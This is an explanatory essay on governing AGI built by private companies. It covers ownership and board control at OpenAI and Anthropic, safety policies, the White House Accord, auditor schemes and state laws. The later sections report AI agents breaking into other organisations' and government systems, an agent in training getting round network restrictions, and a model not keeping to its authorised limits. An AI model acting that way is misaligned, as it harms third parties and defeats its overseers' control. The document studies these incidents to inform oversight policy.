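# Who should govern artificial general intelligence built by private companies, and which institutions could do it

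## What it means to govern AGI, and why the question arises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no generally accepted definition, and those in use differ over which work counts, how skilled the people in the comparison are, and how much a system must do without supervision. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. A few private companies are trying to build one or both. The question of who should decide how they do this, the companies themselves or someone else, is as much about political authority as about engineering.

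Since nobody can say exactly where AGI begins, lawmakers and researchers usually write about the companies closest to it, called frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential case for public oversight, defines a frontier model as one that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a statute. Laws therefore tend to use measurable criteria, such as a company's revenue and its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common compute threshold is 10^26 operations. Compute is a rough proxy for capability because, as the paper also points out, better data or a better algorithm can produce a leading model with less computation.

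### Why a few companies lead

Universities and governments once did much of the leading work in AI but now do very little of it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies account for 87 of them and universities, working alone, for one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The survey relies on a hand-picked dataset, so the exact shares matter less than the size of the gap.

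Capital is the plainest explanation for why private companies, rather than governments, are building AGI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, and spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Most of the four companies' money goes to AI, according to New York Times figures cited in IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Public funding is much smaller. Stanford HAI calculated that the United States put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

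The money buys chips, which few companies make or own. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). *The finances of AI*, also from Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

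Research staff are the other large cost of developing a model. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, an older estimate from Epoch AI, attributed 29–49% of the total to staff and 47–67% to hardware. A newcomer with enough chips would still have to outbid established companies for the people who know how to use them.

This concentration is easy to overstate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly a tenth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Most AI computing power probably serves other purposes. Anyone who wants to govern AGI has few developers to watch and few suppliers who could cut off their computing power, but many chips sit outside the leading laboratories, and someone could in principle use them for the same work.

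### Six powers

People who want AI under "control" may mean anything from reading a company's safety report to seizing its data centres, so it helps to separate six powers.

1. To see, which means to demand information and to inspect. A law could oblige developers to report every serious incident to a public office.
2. To permit or stop training. An agency could forbid a training run above 10^26 operations until the company had shown that thieves could not steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it.
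3. To permit or stop release and internal deployment, the latter being a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. A regulator could keep a new model off the market and also bar the company from setting it to work on its own research.
4. To decide how a model must behave. A legislature could require every model to refuse help with making a biological weapon.
5. To decide who gets access and who profits. A government that owned shares in a developer could pay its citizens a dividend and reserve some of the computing capacity for public hospitals.
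6. To order an emergency shutdown. An official could make a company switch off a model that had begun breaking into other people's computers.

Governance of AGI should cover internal deployment as well as release, because a model can do harm or valuable work before any customer has seen it. Internal deployment matters most if AI systems come to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In that case, a rule that applied only at release would take effect after the important decisions had been made.

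No single body has to hold all six powers, and at present none does. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. Governments hold other powers. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips, and in January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of certain models, though the next administration declined to enforce that measure. Some powers are openly disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the US military not use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. His request led to a dispute over who decides what a model may do when the customer is the state.

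The powers could be divided in other ways. An auditor could inspect without the power to forbid anything, which is close to the role of outside auditors under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. A national regulator could license release while an international body counted chips and the developer still chose its customers. But some of the powers are of little use alone. An official who can order a shutdown but has no right to inspect would have to rely on the press or the company to learn of an emergency.

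Bills before the US Congress already separate the powers in this way. The leading proposals would set federal safety standards and require incident reports and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some lawmakers want certain companies to preserve a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would take the decision whether to build it away from everyone, including public agencies.

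### Four reasons for outside authority

Most companies develop products without asking permission. People who think AGI should be different give four reasons, and each supports a somewhat different set of powers for whoever governs it.

The most familiar reason to govern AGI is harm to outsiders. When a developer sells a model, the buyer and the seller both expect to gain, but a stranger may bear the loss if someone uses the model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Economists call this an externality. Courts can correct many externalities by making whoever caused the harm pay, but a company can lose no more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger catastrophe costs its shareholders nothing extra. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave weapons design, offensive hacking and the evasion of human control as examples of dangerous capabilities, and wrote that the models then in use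 did not appear to have them to a severe degree. By December 2026 the Associated Press was reporting unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models as established fact. Estimates of how much worse things could get are judgements, because nobody can derive them from data. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four.

Competitive pressure would be a problem even if every developer were conscientious. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If both move at the same pace, each takes 50. If one races, cutting safety work to release sooner, while the other slows down, the racer takes 80 and the other 20. Suppose each company that races also causes an expected loss of 20 to itself and 20 to its rival, through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust. The figures are invented, but the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory.

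| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| Company A races | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (60 against 50), and if B races, A still does better by racing (10 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and each ends with 10, when each could have had 50 if both had slowed down. A company gains by racing whenever the extra market share (here 30) exceeds the damage it does to itself (here 20). The table leaves out the damage to outsiders because neither company bears it.

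By the same arithmetic, any penalty above 10 for racing would make slowing down the better choice, whatever the other company does. An outside authority would have to be able to detect racing and impose such a penalty, but it would not need to own the companies or direct their research. An enforceable agreement between the two companies would also work if each could check that the other was keeping it.

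In real competition, the pressure to race may be weaker than in the table. Companies compete repeatedly and can answer restraint with restraint, and customers may pay more for a model they trust. If racing took more than 30 off a company's payoff, each company would slow down without outside help. The pressure may also be stronger, since an authority cannot penalize a rival in a country beyond its reach. Statements by the companies' leaders fit the table only loosely. In the autumn of 2026, many of them said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development, as one would expect of people who would slow down if everyone did. But Chesterman observes that technology companies have tended to accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. A company may also welcome rules because it expects to help write them.

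Another reason is that outsiders cannot judge a model's risks without knowing what it can do and how its developer tested it, and developers have been disclosing less. Stanford HAI found that they withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of several of their largest models or the amount of data used to train them. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since information that helps an inspector may also help a thief or a competitor. Supporters of outside inspection sometimes overlook that a developer may not know what it has made, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, as Anderljung and colleagues stressed. Inspectors with full access to the company's information would have the same gaps in their knowledge. The case for giving inspectors access is therefore strong,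 but it does not establish that they will know when a developer should stop.

Power over society is a separate concern, which would remain even if every model were perfectly safe. A company that alone controlled a superintelligence, run by directors nobody had elected, could outcompete other businesses and perhaps outmanoeuvre the government meant to supervise it. Chesterman sees the beginnings of this in the control that a handful of men in a few jurisdictions already have over computing, cloud services and model development. The concern matters less for testing than for access, profit and the rules for a model's behaviour. It also applies to any government that took the company's place, so it is an argument against giving all six powers to a single holder, public or private.

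### The presumption in favour of private development

The opposing view starts from the principle of liberal law that people may do what the law does not forbid, and that whoever wants to forbid something must give the reason. Developing AI is lawful. It is also productive, in that customers pay for the results, and even Anderljung and colleagues open their case for regulation with the benefits to medicine, education and science. Someone who holds this view can accept that AI carries risks and still ask what harm each proposed control would prevent that existing law does not, and which treatments and discoveries it would delay or prevent.

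That loss is hard to see, which is a reason to take it seriously. Chesterman's example is stem-cell research, in which the United States fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. His example of acting too late is social media, where governments are struggling with the harms after two decades of inaction. President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and has resisted anything that could hinder it. There is also a liberal argument that competing companies check one another's power, and that a licensing office that can refuse newcomers may protect the incumbents it was supposed to restrain.

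Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, accepted that overregulation was a real danger and still concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. The disagreement is largely about who has to prove their case and how strong the evidence must be, and the answer need not be the same for every regulatory power. A ban on training calls for much stronger evidence than a duty to report incidents, because reporting means some paperwork and less secrecy for a developer, while a ban would end its business and deprive the public of whatever the model would have done.

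Six kinds of authority could take on some or all of these powers. The companies could govern themselves through their boards, charters and published safety policies. Courts, insurers and private auditors could hold them to account. A public regulator could license development and release. The state could own the developer, or the public could own it in some other way. An international inspectorate could check that countries were complying with shared limits or a ban. Several governments could also take over the work from private companies and build AGI together.

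## The companies govern themselves

Private companies already exercise most of the six powers over their own models, and many people inside and outside the industry think they should keep them. On this view, a developer is the best judge of what it has built. Its engineers read the logs and run the tests, so they see a failure first, and they can retrain or withdraw a model within days. A legislature may need years to write a rule, and by then developers will have replaced the models the rule was meant for. A developer also has more to lose from a disaster than an inspector. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held more than 240 million shares in September 2026, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each stake was worth about $20 billion at the company's IPO price two months later, and an accident traced to its Claude models could destroy most of that. Anthropic has warned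 investors that the damages from a catastrophe might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

The incentives argument is the weakest part of this case, because the founders also stand to gain enormously if their company wins, and other people bear any damage that exceeds the company's assets. The knowledge argument is harder to answer. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that the companies partly created their own authority. Barkett compared essays published in the autumn of 2024 by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei of Anthropic. Both men treated AGI as the next step in history, conceded some risks within an optimistic story, and made their own companies look indispensable to a good outcome. Two essays are thin evidence about an industry, and Barkett did not study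 whether readers believed them. But some of the companies' advantage in knowledge comes from withholding information that they could show to an inspector.

Even someone who trusts the engineers has to ask who could overrule a chief executive determined to release a model.

### Votes, boards and chief executives

In American company law, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Whoever holds most of the votes therefore controls the company, unless its charter lets someone else choose the directors. The table below applies that rule to five developers. Its sources are the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, press accounts of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and the proxy statements that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, send to their shareholders. For SpaceX, which owns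 xAI, the source is a Reuters account of the company's June 2026 listing, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | Management, the board, or the Foundation's safety committee |
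| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' 50.1% vote decides the other three | The board, four of whose members the Trust can replace | Management or the board |
| Google | Alphabet's shareholders; co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace | Management or the board |
| Meta | Shareholders; chief executive Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Management or the board |
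| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders; chief executive Elon Musk controls the vote | The board, which Musk can replace | Management or the board |

Nobody can remove Zuckerberg or Musk for long without his consent. Founder control does let a company put safety ahead of the next quarter's profit, as its supporters say, but the founder can also ignore shareholders who are worried about safety. Meta spent years resisting investors who raised child protection at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to the Straits Times article.

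OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company, incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose stated in the charter. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", and an earlier version of its charter, from 2021, referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

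This legal form allows a board to give up profit for safety but does little to require it. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders, not the public, can sue over how directors balance these interests. They must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation in 2024.

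### OpenAI and its nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Research soon cost more than donors would give, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investment and pay investors a limited return. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman helped design this arrangement, which was supposed to keep commercial pressure away from decisions about powerful AI.

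In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. At the time, investors valued the company at more than $80 billion. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor; from venture capitalists; and from the company's own staff, who held valuable equity.

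The board needed nobody's permission to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff or Microsoft's money and computers. The directors might have kept more support if they had explained their decision in detail, since employees had little reason to accept the likely loss of their shares. Anyone designing an internal check on a developer has to account for employees who own stock and can leave.

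OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a different recapitalisation, which turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

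Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, allowed OpenAI's restructuring on conditions set out in her statement of no objection and his memorandum of understanding. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's own rules would allow. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

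On paper this is the strongest internal check at any of the five companies, because the committee can stop a single release without dismissing anyone. The committee's independence is less certain, because when the recapitalisation closed, nearly all the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. Most of the directors would therefore have been on both sides of any dispute between the two.

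Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, and the jury concluded that he had known of the relevant conduct by 2021.

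The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, because the jury answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) points out. Musk said he would appeal. The judge was also deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. For now, the attorneys general's conditions are the main outside limit on how OpenAI governs itself.

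### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, gave the power to choose directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Most trusts exist to enrich named beneficiaries, but this one serves the purpose stated in Anthropic's charter, as the Trust's legal designers explain in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees hold a single class of share, Class T, which lets them elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how this power grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money. It now covers four of the seven board seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains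 since* (2026).

The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, and they do not run the company. To stop a release they thought reckless, they would have to persuade the four directors they elected, or replace them with others who would instruct or dismiss the chief executive. The charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major board actions, which gives them some time. Still, this process is better suited to a long disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute over a model due for release within a week.

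Since Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, people have disputed how easily others could strip it of its powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points to a clause that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust's designers had called this a failsafe against trustees who misused their position. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the charter then in force, concluded nearly the opposite, that Anthropic could not disempower the Trust as long as Class T stock existed, though it admitted that this interpretation "seems crazy". The charter and the trust agreement are different documents, and a careful reader evidently could not tell from the published parts which would prevail.

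Anthropic rebuilt its voting structure when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It now has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors get Class A shares with one vote each. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. That share belongs to a company whose members are the seven founders, who decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of them can direct the controlling vote (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Amodei cannot direct it alone, which is the main difference from Meta and SpaceX.

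The founders' share does not elect the Trust's four directors. But the commentator thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of share that votes on a few such matters. If that reading is right, the Trust offers strong protection against outside investors, who cannot outvote anybody, but much less against the people who run the company.

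If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share lapses. The Trust then keeps its seats and ordinary shareholders choose the other directors, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover. In thezvi's judgement, this will happen well after the systems that worry Anthropic most have arrived.

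The listing changes the pressures on the company more than it changes who controls a majority of the votes. It lowers the stake shareholders need to sue over the public benefit purpose from 2% of the shares, worth about $22 billion at the offer price, to $2 million. A plaintiff could argue that the directors gave safety too little weight, or too much. Employees can also sell shares on the open market, some from the first day, so a fall in the price immediately reduces what they can get for them. OpenAI's staff had similar financial reasons to want their chief executive back after the board fired him in 2023.

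Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure. According to The Tech Portal, it has promised to buy or lease about $895 billion worth of goods and services, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue over a year would be about $68 billion, so a long halt in sales would be very expensive. But even before the offering, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the first year's commitments, and it could pause training while still selling its existing models. The money from the offering gives some support to Amodei's claim, made on the day of the listing, that it had strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing. He also promised, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary"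 to be confident that its systems were safe.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

A chief executive's promise carries more weight if a rule backs it. The main candidates for such a rule are safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it will put in place before going further. The company writes the policy, can change it, tests its own model against it and decides whether the model has passed.

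Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the best-known example. The original policy implied, but did not state, that Anthropic would have to pause if a model reached a dangerous level before the matching safeguards were ready. Some employees told a critic that the policy "binds them to a mast", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a history of the policy. But from the start, the company reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

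Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports.

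The change follows from the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that promises to slow down alone either accepts losing ground to its rivals or doesn't mean the promise. Anthropic can fairly say that it replaced a promise it might have broken with one it can keep. But its commitment to slow down is now weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic itself judges how close the race is. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has contained a similar exception since April 2025, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

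The companies' actions later in 2026 are better evidence of how they govern themselves than the wording of their policies. In August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent in training got round network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

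OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Zuckerberg said that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

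Defenders of self-government can cite these decisions as proof. No regulator ordered the pauses, the companies acted within days or weeks of finding a problem, and OpenAI gave up a product launch despite fierce competition. It would be unfair to dismiss these decisions as public relations.

But most of the restraint came after models had already reached other people's systems, and companies had not always acted on the warning signs. According to a New York Times report cited in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI employees warned management months before the July break-in that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during tests, and were told that testing had to keep to the release schedule. If the report is accurate, the company had the knowledge its defenders credit it with but did not use it in time. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered that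 the company's agents had entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The pauses were also short compared with what the companies' own leaders think might be necessary. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down for "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A company can stop for a few weeks to repair a fault without losing its competitive position, but nothing that happened in 2026 shows that one would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

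### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing the industry has to a common rule. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control.

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
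2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord, including the acknowledgment that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

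The Accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that broke it but did not say what they would be. No public authority receives the reports, which is Görgen's main criticism, and OpenAI's recent conduct supports it. According to Görgen, the company learned in August that one of its agents had entered the portal of Australia's public health system but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes, so two companies could pass very different audits.

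The fourth layer depends on the voting structures in the table above. At OpenAI, a committee of the Foundation can already halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. At Meta or SpaceX, the chief executive can remove the directors who would sit on such a committee.

Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a significant positive step" because the leader of every major American laboratory had committed to internal controls and several layers of review. The signatories accepted duties that Congress had not managed to impose, without waiting for a definition of AGI or a new agency. A voluntary text is also easier to correct than a statute, which matters while nobody knows which tests work best. The Trump administration has a further reason to prefer it: the promise of stronger safeguards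 without slowing American companies in their competition with China. However, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes, President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies in 2023. Sceptics can point out that those commitments did not prevent the incidents of 2026.

The Accord does little to resolve the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that races still keeps all of its gain. It could do more if the regular meetings produced a shared standard and a way to check compliance. But competitors who agree on how fast to move may be breaking antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Separately, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which they intend to launch by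 early 2027. Görgen reports that it would, among other things, decide how companies report incidents.

The first evidence that the companies are carrying out the Accord is a timetable. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The White House announced no plan to publish the results.

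## Private auditors, insurers and courts hold developers to account

Under the White House Accord, outside auditors report to the companies that hire them. Some people would give outsiders real authority, while still letting developers build and release models without prior approval. An auditor could withhold a certificate, an insurer could raise a premium, and a court could make the company pay for harm. This appeals to people who distrust both the companies and the state, because no single official could block a new model or protect an established company from newcomers. This approach works only if the outsiders are independent and well informed, and can impose penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company.

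### Competing private regulators

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, set out the best-known version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, to achieve it. Every developer has to hire one of them and follow its rules, but can choose which one and switch later.

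Suppose a legislature set a maximum rate at which a developer's AI agents could enter other people's computers without permission. One private regulator might send engineers to read the training logs. Another might run a second AI system that watched the agents and cut off suspicious connections. The developer would pick whichever cost less or disrupted its work less. The government would revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients exceeded the limit. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on how safe their clients had to be, because the government would have set the same limit for all of them.

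Clark and Hadfield expect competition to produce better tools for regulation, including tools that use AI. Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adds that private regulators could serve countries with different requirements without a global agreement. It also concedes that the model will not work in every circumstance.

One such circumstance is a risk that the government cannot measure. Officials can count break-ins, but waiting for an engineered pandemic to show that a regulator had failed would be too dangerous, and a regulator with poor methods might go for years without one. For the worst risks, the government would have to judge regulators' methods instead of their results, which would take much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

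### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, draws on Hadfield and Clark's work but makes participation optional. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. To hold a certificate, a developer would submit to an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue it for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. A developer could also stay out of the scheme and remain open to those lawsuits.

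Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke a certifier's licence, a remedy he calls a blunt instrument. If companies A and B share a lax certifier and one of B's models does serious harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and both companies lose their legal protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But the commission might hesitate to act, since a single revocation could expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits.

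The protection does not cover a developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Nor does it cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as Ball's example of a model that escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. He thought few people would dispute that OpenAI should be liable for that. The break-ins of 2026 were more like that example than like misuse by customers. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Ball's scheme would have left such a case to the courts.

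Ball's scheme is weaker when a customer uses a model to build a weapon. The victims could sue the customer, who would rarely have enough money to compensate them, but they could not sue a certified developer unless they proved serious misconduct. Ball suggests that a legislature could withdraw the protection above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. That would keep developers exposed to the largest claims but make the certificate less attractive to them.

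### What California and Illinois enacted

An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 was close to Ball's model. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The legislature dropped both provisions, as the amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder version on 9 September 2026, together with Assembly Bill 1405, which regulates auditors.

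SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. The law gives these organisations no right to enter a laboratory or test a model, so their access depends on their contract with the developer. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The early version would have given a careful developer a presumption in its favour, but now the developer can only use the audit as an argument to a jury.

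Part of AB 1405 is compulsory. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether a company's internal controls comply with California's AI laws. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not review their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Each report must describe the limits of the audit, so a reader would learn if the developer had withheld something. But the auditor delivers the report to the company, not the public.

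The statutes gave the agency until January 2028 to write its criteria and until January 2029 to open the register. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved those deadlines up to 1 May and 1 December 2027. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed both bills, arguing that California was inventing its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), though neither required it to accept an audit.

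Illinois's law, SB 315, requires safety audits, as Crowell & Moring note, whereas California lets developers decide whether to have them.

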